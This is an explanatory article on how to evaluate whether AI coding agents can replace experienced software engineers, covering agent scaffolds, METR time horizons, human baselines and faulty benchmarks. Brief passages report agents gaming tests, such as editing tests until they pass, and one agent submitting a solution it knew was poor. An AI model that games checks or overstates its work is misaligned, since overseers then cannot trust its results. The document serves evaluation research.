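# Can AI agents replace experienced software professionals? How to measure it and what the measurements show

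## What it means for an agent to replace an experienced professional

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a computer, receives the results, and continues until it ends the run or exhausts its budget. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that can read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's own machine. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call software engineering the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along, and software engineers have adopted the tools exceptionally fast. The profession is therefore a good test case for whether an agent can replace an experienced worker.

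Experienced software professionals write and maintain large programs, or run the servers, databases and networks that those programs depend on. Much of the argument about replacing them is over the word "replace", which can mean finishing one assigned repair or doing the whole job. The answer also depends on which professional the agent is compared with. Someone who has maintained a program for years works many times faster on it than an equally skilled contractor who has just started on it.

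### From model to agent

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. On its own, it cannot open a file or run a program. The scaffold is the program around the model that makes this possible by supplying tools, prompts, memory and the loop in which the model works. Many engineers call it a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that people in the field often blur such terms. An "evaluation harness" is a different system, which assigns test tasks and then records and grades the attempts.

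Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives a small example. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a code file called auth.ts. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code does what it should.) The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. After receiving them, it sends an edit to auth.ts and requests another test run, in which all three tests pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in a plain sentence. The loop ends there because that reply contains no tool request.

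This repeated cycle of request, action and result is called the agent loop, and a larger job can repeat it dozens of times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each time Codex queries the model, it sends the whole conversation again with the latest result added at the end, so the prompt grows with every step. Eventually the prompt nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including its own answer. The scaffold then compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost when this happens, so a programmer who says "leave the login page alone" in the first minute should store that rule in a file that the scaffold includes in every request.

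The token budget separately limits how much text a model may read and write during a whole task. An agent can continue past the limit of its context window by compacting, but the run ends when the budget runs out. Claude Code lets the user cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. In the auth.ts case, a cap of two passes would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it edited anything. An evaluator would then have recorded a failure for a model that can fix the bug. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. Anthropic makes this point about the model and scaffold, saying that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the two working together.

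The agent's closing message is weak evidence of success. When a flight-booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises checking the database for the reservation. For auth.ts, the equivalent is to rerun the tests and check whether the agent fixed the code or changed the tests until they passed. Changing the tests would be cheating, which means earning a passing grade without doing the intended task.

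### Finishing a task, being reliable, holding the job

The weakest claim about replacement is that an agent finishes a specified task as well as a professional would, with people still doing the work that leads up to the task. Before the agent started on auth.ts, for example, somebody had noticed the failures, traced them to a file and decided that they were worth fixing.

To support the claim that an agent can replace an experienced professional, an evaluator needs tasks that professionals recognise as their own kind of work, attempts by agents and by skilled people under the same instructions, and a grade that neither side can influence. The instructions must be precise. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, judging independently, should agree on whether an attempt passed. Working as well as a professional also usually means more than passing tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures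 what AI agents can do, tried a stricter standard in a small exercise reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A program's maintainers marked proposed changes to it as they would mark a colleague's. A change got no marks if it needed a fundamental rework, a quarter if it needed minor corrections before they could accept it, three quarters if they could accept it with quibbles, and full marks if they could accept it as it stood.

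A stronger claim is that the agent does such tasks reliably and without help. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, while the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three tries, the first figure is about 98% and the second, which is Anthropic's example, is about 42%. A firm can rely on the first figure if it can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, say by running a test, but it needs to consider the second if it sends the agent's work straight to customers.

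An average over many tasks also doesn't show which ones an agent can do reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could delegate tasks in the first group with some confidence if they knew beforehand which ones those were, but would otherwise have to check all of the agent's work.

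Evidence of reliability has to include repeated runs of each task and a record of every time a person stepped in. It also requires many tasks. METR (2026) estimated that measuring performance at a 99% success rate would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, because otherwise the faulty tasks alone would keep every model below 99%. Such high rates matter because some work, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, is not worth automating until the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Counting interventions can also mislead, since an agent that needs half as many may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. OpenAI estimated the rate of unaided success on its own researchers' assignments, and TechRadar reported the figures in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour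 research tasks*.

The strongest claim is that an agent can take over the whole job, including deciding what to do, dealing with colleagues and answering for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses the middle layer, execution. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a related argument about email in 2025. Models write a reasonable email faster than anyone, but people still write their own because the model lacks context, such as whether they want the job on offer, how their week looks, or what they agreed last Tuesday. The right response to a request made to a software engineer often depends on similar context. "Can you make the export faster?" may call for new code, a question about who complained, or a polite refusal.

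Self-contained tests, however hard, cannot establish that an agent can replace an experienced professional. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated rate. Because none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, METR found no right answer to whether a three-year time horizon would mean three years of competent work with ordinary feedback from a manager or three years of doing the job alone. Direct evidence would come from agents that hold a role for months, with incomplete requests and changing priorities, and from an honest account of what broke and who repaired it.

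Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the different dates at which 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to see whether faster coding led to more finished software or to changes in employment. Part of the gain from agents was held up at code review, where engineers check a change before accepting it. Review also involves responsibility, the part of the job that is hardest to test. A firm needs somebody to respond when its service fails at night, and as long as that is a person, she has good reason to read the code before it is released. OpenAI describes a similar division of work between people and its agents. "People still set our research priorities," it wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and people also judge the results and decide what to deploy.

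A firm could still cut staff if only the weaker claims were true. If agents reliably did most of the coding, six engineers might do the work that ten did before, and each of the six would still have a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expected that if agents scored high on tests of office and freelance work, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. They did not read such scores as a sign that agents could do whole jobs.

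### Which professional?

Most published comparisons measure the agent against a low-context worker, who is skilled but new to the project. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they lack context, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a software package's maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, go straight to the right file, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

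METR compared maintainers and contractors on a handful of real problems from one of its own code repositories. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One problem, a script that crashed over a missing image file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions earned full marks. A harder one took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's change still needed corrections. An agent that matches the contractor on the first problem has completed an 81-minute task by the contractor's time, but it saves the firm only five minutes if a maintainer would otherwise have done the work.

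The sample is tiny and comes from a single organisation, so the exact ratio should not carry much weight. It probably shrinks on longer projects, as the newcomer learns what the maintainer already knows; the same paper assumes that new hires begin to generate value after about a month. But the direction of the difference is hard to doubt. Comparing an agent with a contractor is fair because both start with no knowledge of the project, but a firm considering replacing its maintainer needs to compare the agent with the maintainer.

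By 2026 an agent could also be compared with a professional who uses AI. METR began an experiment in August 2025 to time developers with and without AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that so many developers had declined to take part, because they did not want to work without AI, that the results were unreliable. Some of those who did take part ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. An unassisted professional is becoming an artificial comparison. The more useful test compares an agent working alone with an agent directed by an experienced person, using the same model and budget. If the person improves the result, replacing her loses that improvement, even where the agent alone beats an unaided human.

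### Where opinion divides

Optimists hold that agents are quickly catching up with experienced professionals on work that can be checked, and that this trend matters more than what any one model fails at today. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

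Sceptics argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, overstate what agents do in real work, because someone has already separated each task from its context and written the instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that better models alone will not be enough to automate deciding and delivering.

Another group thinks much of the remaining gap comes from the scaffold and from elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into prompts, tools and scaffold to bring out what a model can do. If so, a low score may reflect clumsy tools or a short time limit, as Brand and Burnham suspected of some of the benchmarks they reviewed. This view is compatible with either of the other positions, since better tools might raise an agent's scores without giving it information about what a colleague wants.

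### The order of an evaluation

METR's procedure for a new model is a reasonable template for the middle of the process. An evaluator of professional work needs something before it and something after:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the job and have skilled people do them, to obtain a human baseline: the measured time or quality that serves as the standard of comparison.
2. Build the agent. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set, separate from the tasks that will count, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability.
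3. Set the limits on tokens and time, and find out how much of the performance comes from the scaffold.
4. Run every task several times. METR makes six independent runs per task, about a thousand in all, and the whole exercise usually takes at least one to two weeks because machinery and tasks break along the way.
5. Grade the work, then look for cheating and for runs that the budget cut short. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and reading by hand, and several people review them. A task that no agent ever passes is, in Anthropic's experience, usually a broken task, which sends the evaluator back to the first step.
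6. Summarise the results as success rates or a time horizon, with the uncertainty attached.
7. Compare the summary with whole projects and with professionals' daily work, counting what the agent cost to run and what its failures cost to repair.

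## Choosing the tasks and timing human experts on them

An evaluator can write new tasks or take them from the history of real projects. METR mostly writes its own. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from open-source projects, whose code and history are public. The agent gets the project's code from before a past bug fix or new feature, along with a description of what was wanted, and has to make the change. A grader then runs tests of the new behaviour and checks that the rest of the program still works. This method supplies hundreds of real problems with little effort, but people wrote the descriptions and tests to get changes into their own projects, not to evaluate agents.

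### METR's tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds and mostly measure knowledge, such as which of four files is a shell script. METR added these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, take from one minute to 30 hours. One of them, which takes about 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. The other seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are eight-hour engineering problems in machine learning research.

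Each task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It contrasts such problems with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

A task also has to be self-contained, so that someone new to the project can do it from the instructions alone. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a long task in which the tester writes code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when payments arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. In a company, working out what those instructions should say might be much of the work.

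METR lists other ways in which its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the list as evidence that the tasks are too contrived to reveal much. A program must be able to score every task, which tends to exclude work that calls for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. To see how much these differences matter, METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. METR considers even these tasks much cleaner than most paid work, so the result is better evidence for METR's trend than for any claim about what agents can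 do in an office.

The choice of tasks also changes the scores. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. It had no strict rule for admitting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

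Like most benchmark builders, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. One of its researchers acknowledges that selecting tasks this way could also bias the comparison between people and models, even though METR tries to make each task equally fair to both.

METR's November 2026 update restores some of the judgment that automatic scoring had excluded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates some would take people far longer than any in the original suite. One task was to design a new AI evaluation. METR's staff scored the models' designs and judged none useful.

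### How METR times people

METR's testers are contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have five years' experience on average, and those who attempt the software tasks have more. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

The standard for passing is also the same. Where a task produces a score rather than a pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark. For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the score the testers were trying to reach. METR treats every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, so the pass mark for those tasks is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

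For the original suite, METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On tasks of up to 30 seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. On longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558, or about half.

METR says that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task and had weak incentives to finish the long ones, so it does not conclude that skilled people can do only half of this work. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the human failures are still worth using, because comparing agents with imperfect people is a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed 50% or 80% pass rate. An agent that passes half of the long tasks may be close to the testers' own pass rate, but testers who stopped trying don't show how well an engineer would do when their job depends on the result.

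METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. The geometric mean suits data in which people's times differ by multiples, because a tester who takes twice the typical time and one who takes half of it cancel out. A single very slow tester also affects it less than an ordinary average. It also matches METR's formula for the time horizon, which uses the logarithm of task length. An ordinary average would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

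When nobody completes a task, or too few people do to give a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. People typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in the suite, and METR uses an expert's figure for 29% of the tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Most of the missing times are for the longest tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

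### What to do with a failed attempt

Suppose four testers attempt a task. Three pass it, after 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up after 10. The length of the task depends on what the evaluator does with those four numbers:

| Method | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes (METR's method) | 4 hours |
| Ordinary average of the three successes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
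| Geometric mean of all four, as if the fourth tester had passed at 10 hours | about 5 hours |
| Survival analysis, with the fourth time entered as "more than 10 hours" | about 5 hours 40 minutes |

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times that had not ended when a study closed, such as the lifetimes of patients who were still alive. The calculation in the last row assumes that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve. It fits this curve to three known times and one known only to exceed 10 hours, then takes the time by which half of all testers would have finished.

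The right method depends on why the fourth tester didn't finish. If she was working steadily and ran out of time, survival analysis handles her attempt correctly. If she was stuck and had no prospect of finishing, even 5 hours 40 minutes is probably too short. But if she misread the instructions in the first minute, her 10 hours are weak evidence of the task's difficulty, and it is reasonable to leave her out. Evaluators therefore need to record why people fail as well as when they stop.

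In November 2026, ErnestScribbler re-analyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting the failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. A three-hour horizon would become roughly 3.8 to 4.4 hours. The agents' results are the same, but their horizons rise because the tasks they passed now count as longer.

The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Making every task 40% longer also makes every model's horizon 40% longer, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Random errors in the human times also have little effect. Including them widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and METR's own checks found that random noise changed its results little.

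A consistent error is more serious. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The three-hour horizon could then be between about 1.3 and 6.9 hours. Witkin complains that METR relies on an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. Judging by these results, the bias is the bigger problem. If the testers come from a pool that is slower than the engineers an agent might replace, hiring more of them from the same pool would not correct the error.

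Errors can distort the trend only if they change with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, and has asked METR for the data. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a similar worry. Most of the long tasks' lengths are estimates, so a consistent mistake in estimating them could distort the apparent speed-up of progress in 2025.

### Contractors, maintainers and task difficulty

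METR measured one bias in the human times by comparing contractors with maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster. It also ran agents on the same problems, and the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted but about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted. A METR time horizon therefore reflects how long work would take a contractor. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes.

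Though the sample is tiny, the ratio indicates that the most important correction for judging replacement is to use maintainers' times instead of contractors'. That could shorten horizons several times over, while counting failed attempts lengthens them by less than half. METR also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, which matters for claims that agents can replace those companies' own staff.

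The measured rate of progress can depend on whose time is used to set task lengths. SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench filtered for clearly described problems whose solutions a program can check. Its task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. Time horizons that METR calculated from these estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. One explanation METR offers is that the estimates underestimate a contractor's time most on the easiest tasks. Older models, which pass mainly easy tasks, would then get horizons that are too short, making progress look too fast.

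Even an accurate human time can be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for agents. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rose as the time people needed went from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, longer tasks were generally harder, roughly as METR's method assumes. OpenAI found that models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, did not depend on how much a job paid, although pay should roughly follow the hours of work. The METR researcher who mentions this result says he still doesn't know the reason.

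### Broken tasks

A score is also misleading if the tasks are faulty. Early in 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected the problems for their many failures. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 16% of all its problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability and encouraged others to switch to SWE-bench Pro.

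SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, which a program also collects from the history of code repositories. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

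OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four kinds, which are easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose the instructions are to let users export a report as a spreadsheet:

- An overly strict test fails a working export because the programmer gave an internal function a different name from the original author's.
- An underspecified description leaves out a date format that the hidden test requires and that nobody could reasonably guess.
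- A misleading description sends the programmer towards one file format when the test expects another.
- A low-coverage test checks only that a file appears, so an empty spreadsheet passes.

The first three faults make capable agents look worse than they are, and the last makes weak agents look better. The engineers found low-coverage tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than any other fault, while the agents that reviewed it found them in only 4.1%.

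Tests that reject correct work cannot have been the only problem. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be for correct work, since a flawed test can still accept a correct solution. Others may come from tests that check too little, or from a model that has seen the original answer.

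OpenAI attributes these faults to the way such benchmarks are made. Maintainers and contributors often settle what a change should do in long message threads, so the first description may not match the final code, and the tests check for one particular solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. Timing people on every task would have exposed many of the faults, because skilled engineers would have had good reason to report tests that rejected their working solutions.

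### Leaked tasks

Training contamination occurs when a model learns from a test's problems or answers before being tested. Tasks from public projects are particularly exposed because the original repair and the discussion that led to it are online. OpenAI's first audit found that leading models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems. A contaminated model may reproduce a repair that it could not have worked out, and its score will then overstate how well it would do on a company's private code.

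METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished. When it tests an open-source model through an outside computing service, it uses only services that agree not to keep the data. These precautions protect the exact tasks, but a company can still train on similar ones. *how to game the metr plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its model's score by training on them, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data, though this evidence supports the long-run trend more than it supports any single model's score.

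According to METR, AI companies train their models extensively on problems that a program can score, and they could use any task that METR can score automatically in the same way. METR's researcher writes that a benchmark will overestimate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones the companies train on, which he considers hard to achieve.

### Checks for a claim of human-level performance

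A reader who meets the claim that an agent works "at the level of a human expert" can ask:

- Who were the people, and did they know the project? A claim about replacing a program's maintainers needs maintainers' times, or at least an estimate of how much faster they are than the people in the test.
- How many people attempted each task, and how many passed? The evaluator should report failed attempts with the reasons for them, and show the result both with and without them.
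- Did someone measure the human times near the length being claimed? A suite can have hundreds of measured short tasks and still depend on guesses at eight hours.
- Did the people have the agent's instructions, tools and pass mark, and enough reason to finish? Bonuses for finishing a 20-hour task make its human times more believable.
- Has a skilled person who had not seen the answer passed the task? If not, the reader should look for an independent review of its instructions and tests.
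- When did the tasks become public? Results on tasks written after the model's training ended, and kept private since, carry more weight.
- Would the conclusion hold if the human times were wrong by a factor of two? A claim that agents have gone from minutes to hours probably would. A claim that one model's time horizon is 20% longer than another's would not, and METR's researcher says it makes little sense to care about gaps that small.

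## Building the agent: loops, subagents and recursion

Once the tasks and human times are ready, evaluators need an agent to attempt the tasks. They usually don't modify the model, so most of their choices concern the scaffold, which determines what the model sees at each step, when it acts, how its work is checked, and what happens when the conversation exceeds the context window. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found that 11 combine several kinds of loop. An engineer can therefore combine planning, testing and retrying in one agent, though each can fail differently.

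### The plain loop

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the simplest agent loop and the main one in seven of the 13 scaffolds. The model writes out its reasoning before each request, but the cycle is the one that repaired auth.ts:

```
conversation = [instructions, task]
while budget remains:
    reply = model(conversation)
    if reply requests no tool:
        return reply
    result = run_tool(reply)
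    conversation = conversation + [reply, result]
return "out of budget"
```

A model that has to write a repair in one go must guess what the rest of the program looks like. In a loop, it can open the file, see that a function takes two arguments instead of one, and revise the repair. A loop isn't always necessary. Agentless, another of the scaffolds Rombaut examined, follows a fixed sequence in which the model finds the likely location of the bug, writes repairs and ranks them. Its developers reported that it can match or beat agents on SWE-bench.

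Nothing in a plain loop stops the model from repeating the same steps. In one set of logs that Rombaut reviews, failed runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones, and in another, failures used up to four times the resources of successes. Late steps also use more tokens than early ones because the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time. Rombaut warns that some of these log studies ran different models in different scaffolds, so they can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused an agent's behaviour.

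### Planning before acting

A plan is meant to keep a long task on course. Claude Code and Codex both prompt the model to use to-do lists. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a stricter version that completely separates planning from action. The model first writes a plan without access to any tools. It then starts again from a new prompt that contains the plan and uses tools to carry it out.

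A plan made without tools rests on guesses about files that the model hasn't opened. Starace expected this design to do better than the others on tasks that involve reading files, but it didn't. An agent can also stick to a plan for too long. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR tentatively attributes this to a strong drive to tick items off a list and an aversion to unticking them. A scaffold that includes planning therefore also needs a rule for abandoning the plan, such as reconsidering it whenever a test fails.

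### Proposing several actions and rating them

In the plain loop, the scaffold carries out the first action the model generates. In METR's Triframe scaffold, before every action, an advisor subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents each propose an action, and several rater subagents compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024.

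Deliberation is most useful when an action is hard to undo or uses up something scarce. In one of METR's tasks, the agent can query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. Rechecking the script before running it might have caught the mistake.

Triframe needs several model calls for every action. Its raters also judge each proposal before its effects are known, and if they run on the same model as the actors, they may make the same mistakes. Preliminary measurements at METR suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, so extra deliberation doesn't help every model. Starace's similarly named planner-actor-rater design rates work after it is done. A planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews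 the progress and decides whether the work is finished or needs revision.

### Running tests and trying again

Running tests shows the agent what its code does. In the generate-test-repair loop, the agent writes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and revises. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) added a form of memory, in which the agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads the note before the next one.

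Revising an attempt keeps whatever was right in it, but can also keep a mistaken idea about the cause of the bug. A scaffold can avoid this by starting several attempts from scratch and choosing among them. Tree search is a compromise in which the scaffold returns to an earlier point in the run, tries a different action there, and uses scores to decide which branches to explore further. Moatless Tools, one of the scaffolds in Rombaut's collection, works this way.

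All of these designs need a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. If the agent writes its own tests, one misreading of the request can produce both the wrong code and a test that accepts it. Rombaut cites evidence that prompting an agent to write tests, or not to, changed its success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Suppose each attempt at a repair has a 35% chance of being right and the attempts are independent. The chance that four attempts all fail is 0.65⁴, or about 18%. If a perfect checker picks out a correct repair whenever there is one, a loop of four attempts succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with 35% for a single attempt.

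Now suppose that the checker passes every right repair but also 30% of the wrong ones, and that the loop stops at the first pass. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- It is right and the checker accepts it, with probability 0.35.
- It is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.195.
- It is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455. The loop then tries again.

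The loop makes another attempt only if the checker has rejected all the earlier ones, so the average number of attempts is 1 + 0.455 + 0.455² + 0.455³, or about 1.756. The checker accepts a right result with probability 0.35 × 1.756, or about 61%, and a wrong one with probability 0.195 × 1.756, or about 34%. In the remaining 4% of cases it rejects all four attempts.

Extra attempts do little to improve this. However many attempts the loop makes, only 0.35 ÷ 0.545, or about 64%, of accepted repairs are right, so the overall success rate can't exceed that. Halving the checker's error rate to 15% raises the success rate to 71% with the same four attempts, so money is better spent on improving the tests than on more attempts.

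| Arrangement | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 35% | 65% | none |
| Four attempts, perfect checker | 82% | none | 18% |
| Four attempts, checker passes 15% of wrong answers | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Four attempts, checker passes 30% of wrong answers | 61% | 34% | 4% |
| The same, but with some tasks always or never solved | 43% | 45% | 12% |

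The last row drops the assumption that attempts are independent, which rarely holds. METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, passed some tasks every time and failed others every time. Suppose an agent always solves 20% of its tasks, never solves 50%, and solves the remaining 30% half the time. Its average success rate is still 35%, but four attempts with a perfect checker now solve only 48% of the tasks, because retrying helps only with the third group. With the checker that passes 30% of wrong answers, the loop delivers slightly more wrong repairs than right ones, because each further attempt at a task the agent can't do gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer.

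A loop can run for thousands of rounds if the checker is good enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is an evolutionary search over programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The system picks some of the better programs found so far, asks language models to propose changes to them, runs and scores the results, and stores the promising ones for later rounds. The search can work even when most proposals are useless, as long as the scores identify the few good ones.

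This suits work with a numerical goal, such as making a function faster or packing jobs onto servers more tightly. Google reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. That is a real gain on a systems engineer's problem, but people had already turned the problem into a score. Nothing in the search protects qualities that the score leaves out. For example, a search that scores a web page only on loading time may remove the features people use.

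### When the context window fills

Compaction, which replaces the older conversation with a summary, is the usual remedy for a full context window. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical procedure. When the remaining space falls below a threshold, the scaffold adds an instruction to summarise what the rest of the task will need. The model writes the summary, and the scaffold builds a new context from it and a word-for-word copy of the latest state of the work. *AutoCompact* (2026) lets the agent choose when to summarise, for instance after finding the cause of a bug and before starting the repair, whereas a threshold might trigger a summary in the middle of the search.

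In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse an agent does after its history is summarised. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. The agent often repeated work until its steps ran out when a summary left something out, and tended to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

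The test was strict because a continuation failed if it took even one step more than the original run, even when the summary was perfect. Some of the loss may therefore not be due to compaction. The coding runs were also short, averaging 8,800 tokens, so compacting them to a tenth of that length left little room for detail.

Summarizing the conversation hurt coding less than web research, and the gap was wider when the summary came later. When it came a quarter of the way through the run, the agent finished 64.0% of the coding tasks and 52.9% of the web research tasks. When it came three quarters of the way through, the figures were 86.1% and 34.6%. A coding agent's progress is mostly in the code, which the summary doesn't change, but a research agent's findings are mostly in the conversation that gets summarized.

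A summary can also make an agent lose track of its progress. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up again anything it has forgotten. Deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarising them, or slightly better, at three of the four context limits. Summarising did better only at the tightest limit, where it scored 72.8% against 42.2% for deletion. The researchers also asked the agent to make the final decision of each run again, repeatedly. At the tightest limit, it ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and in 66.6% when it had the full history, so the agent had often finished without recognising it. The study is preliminary, and this test used a single model.

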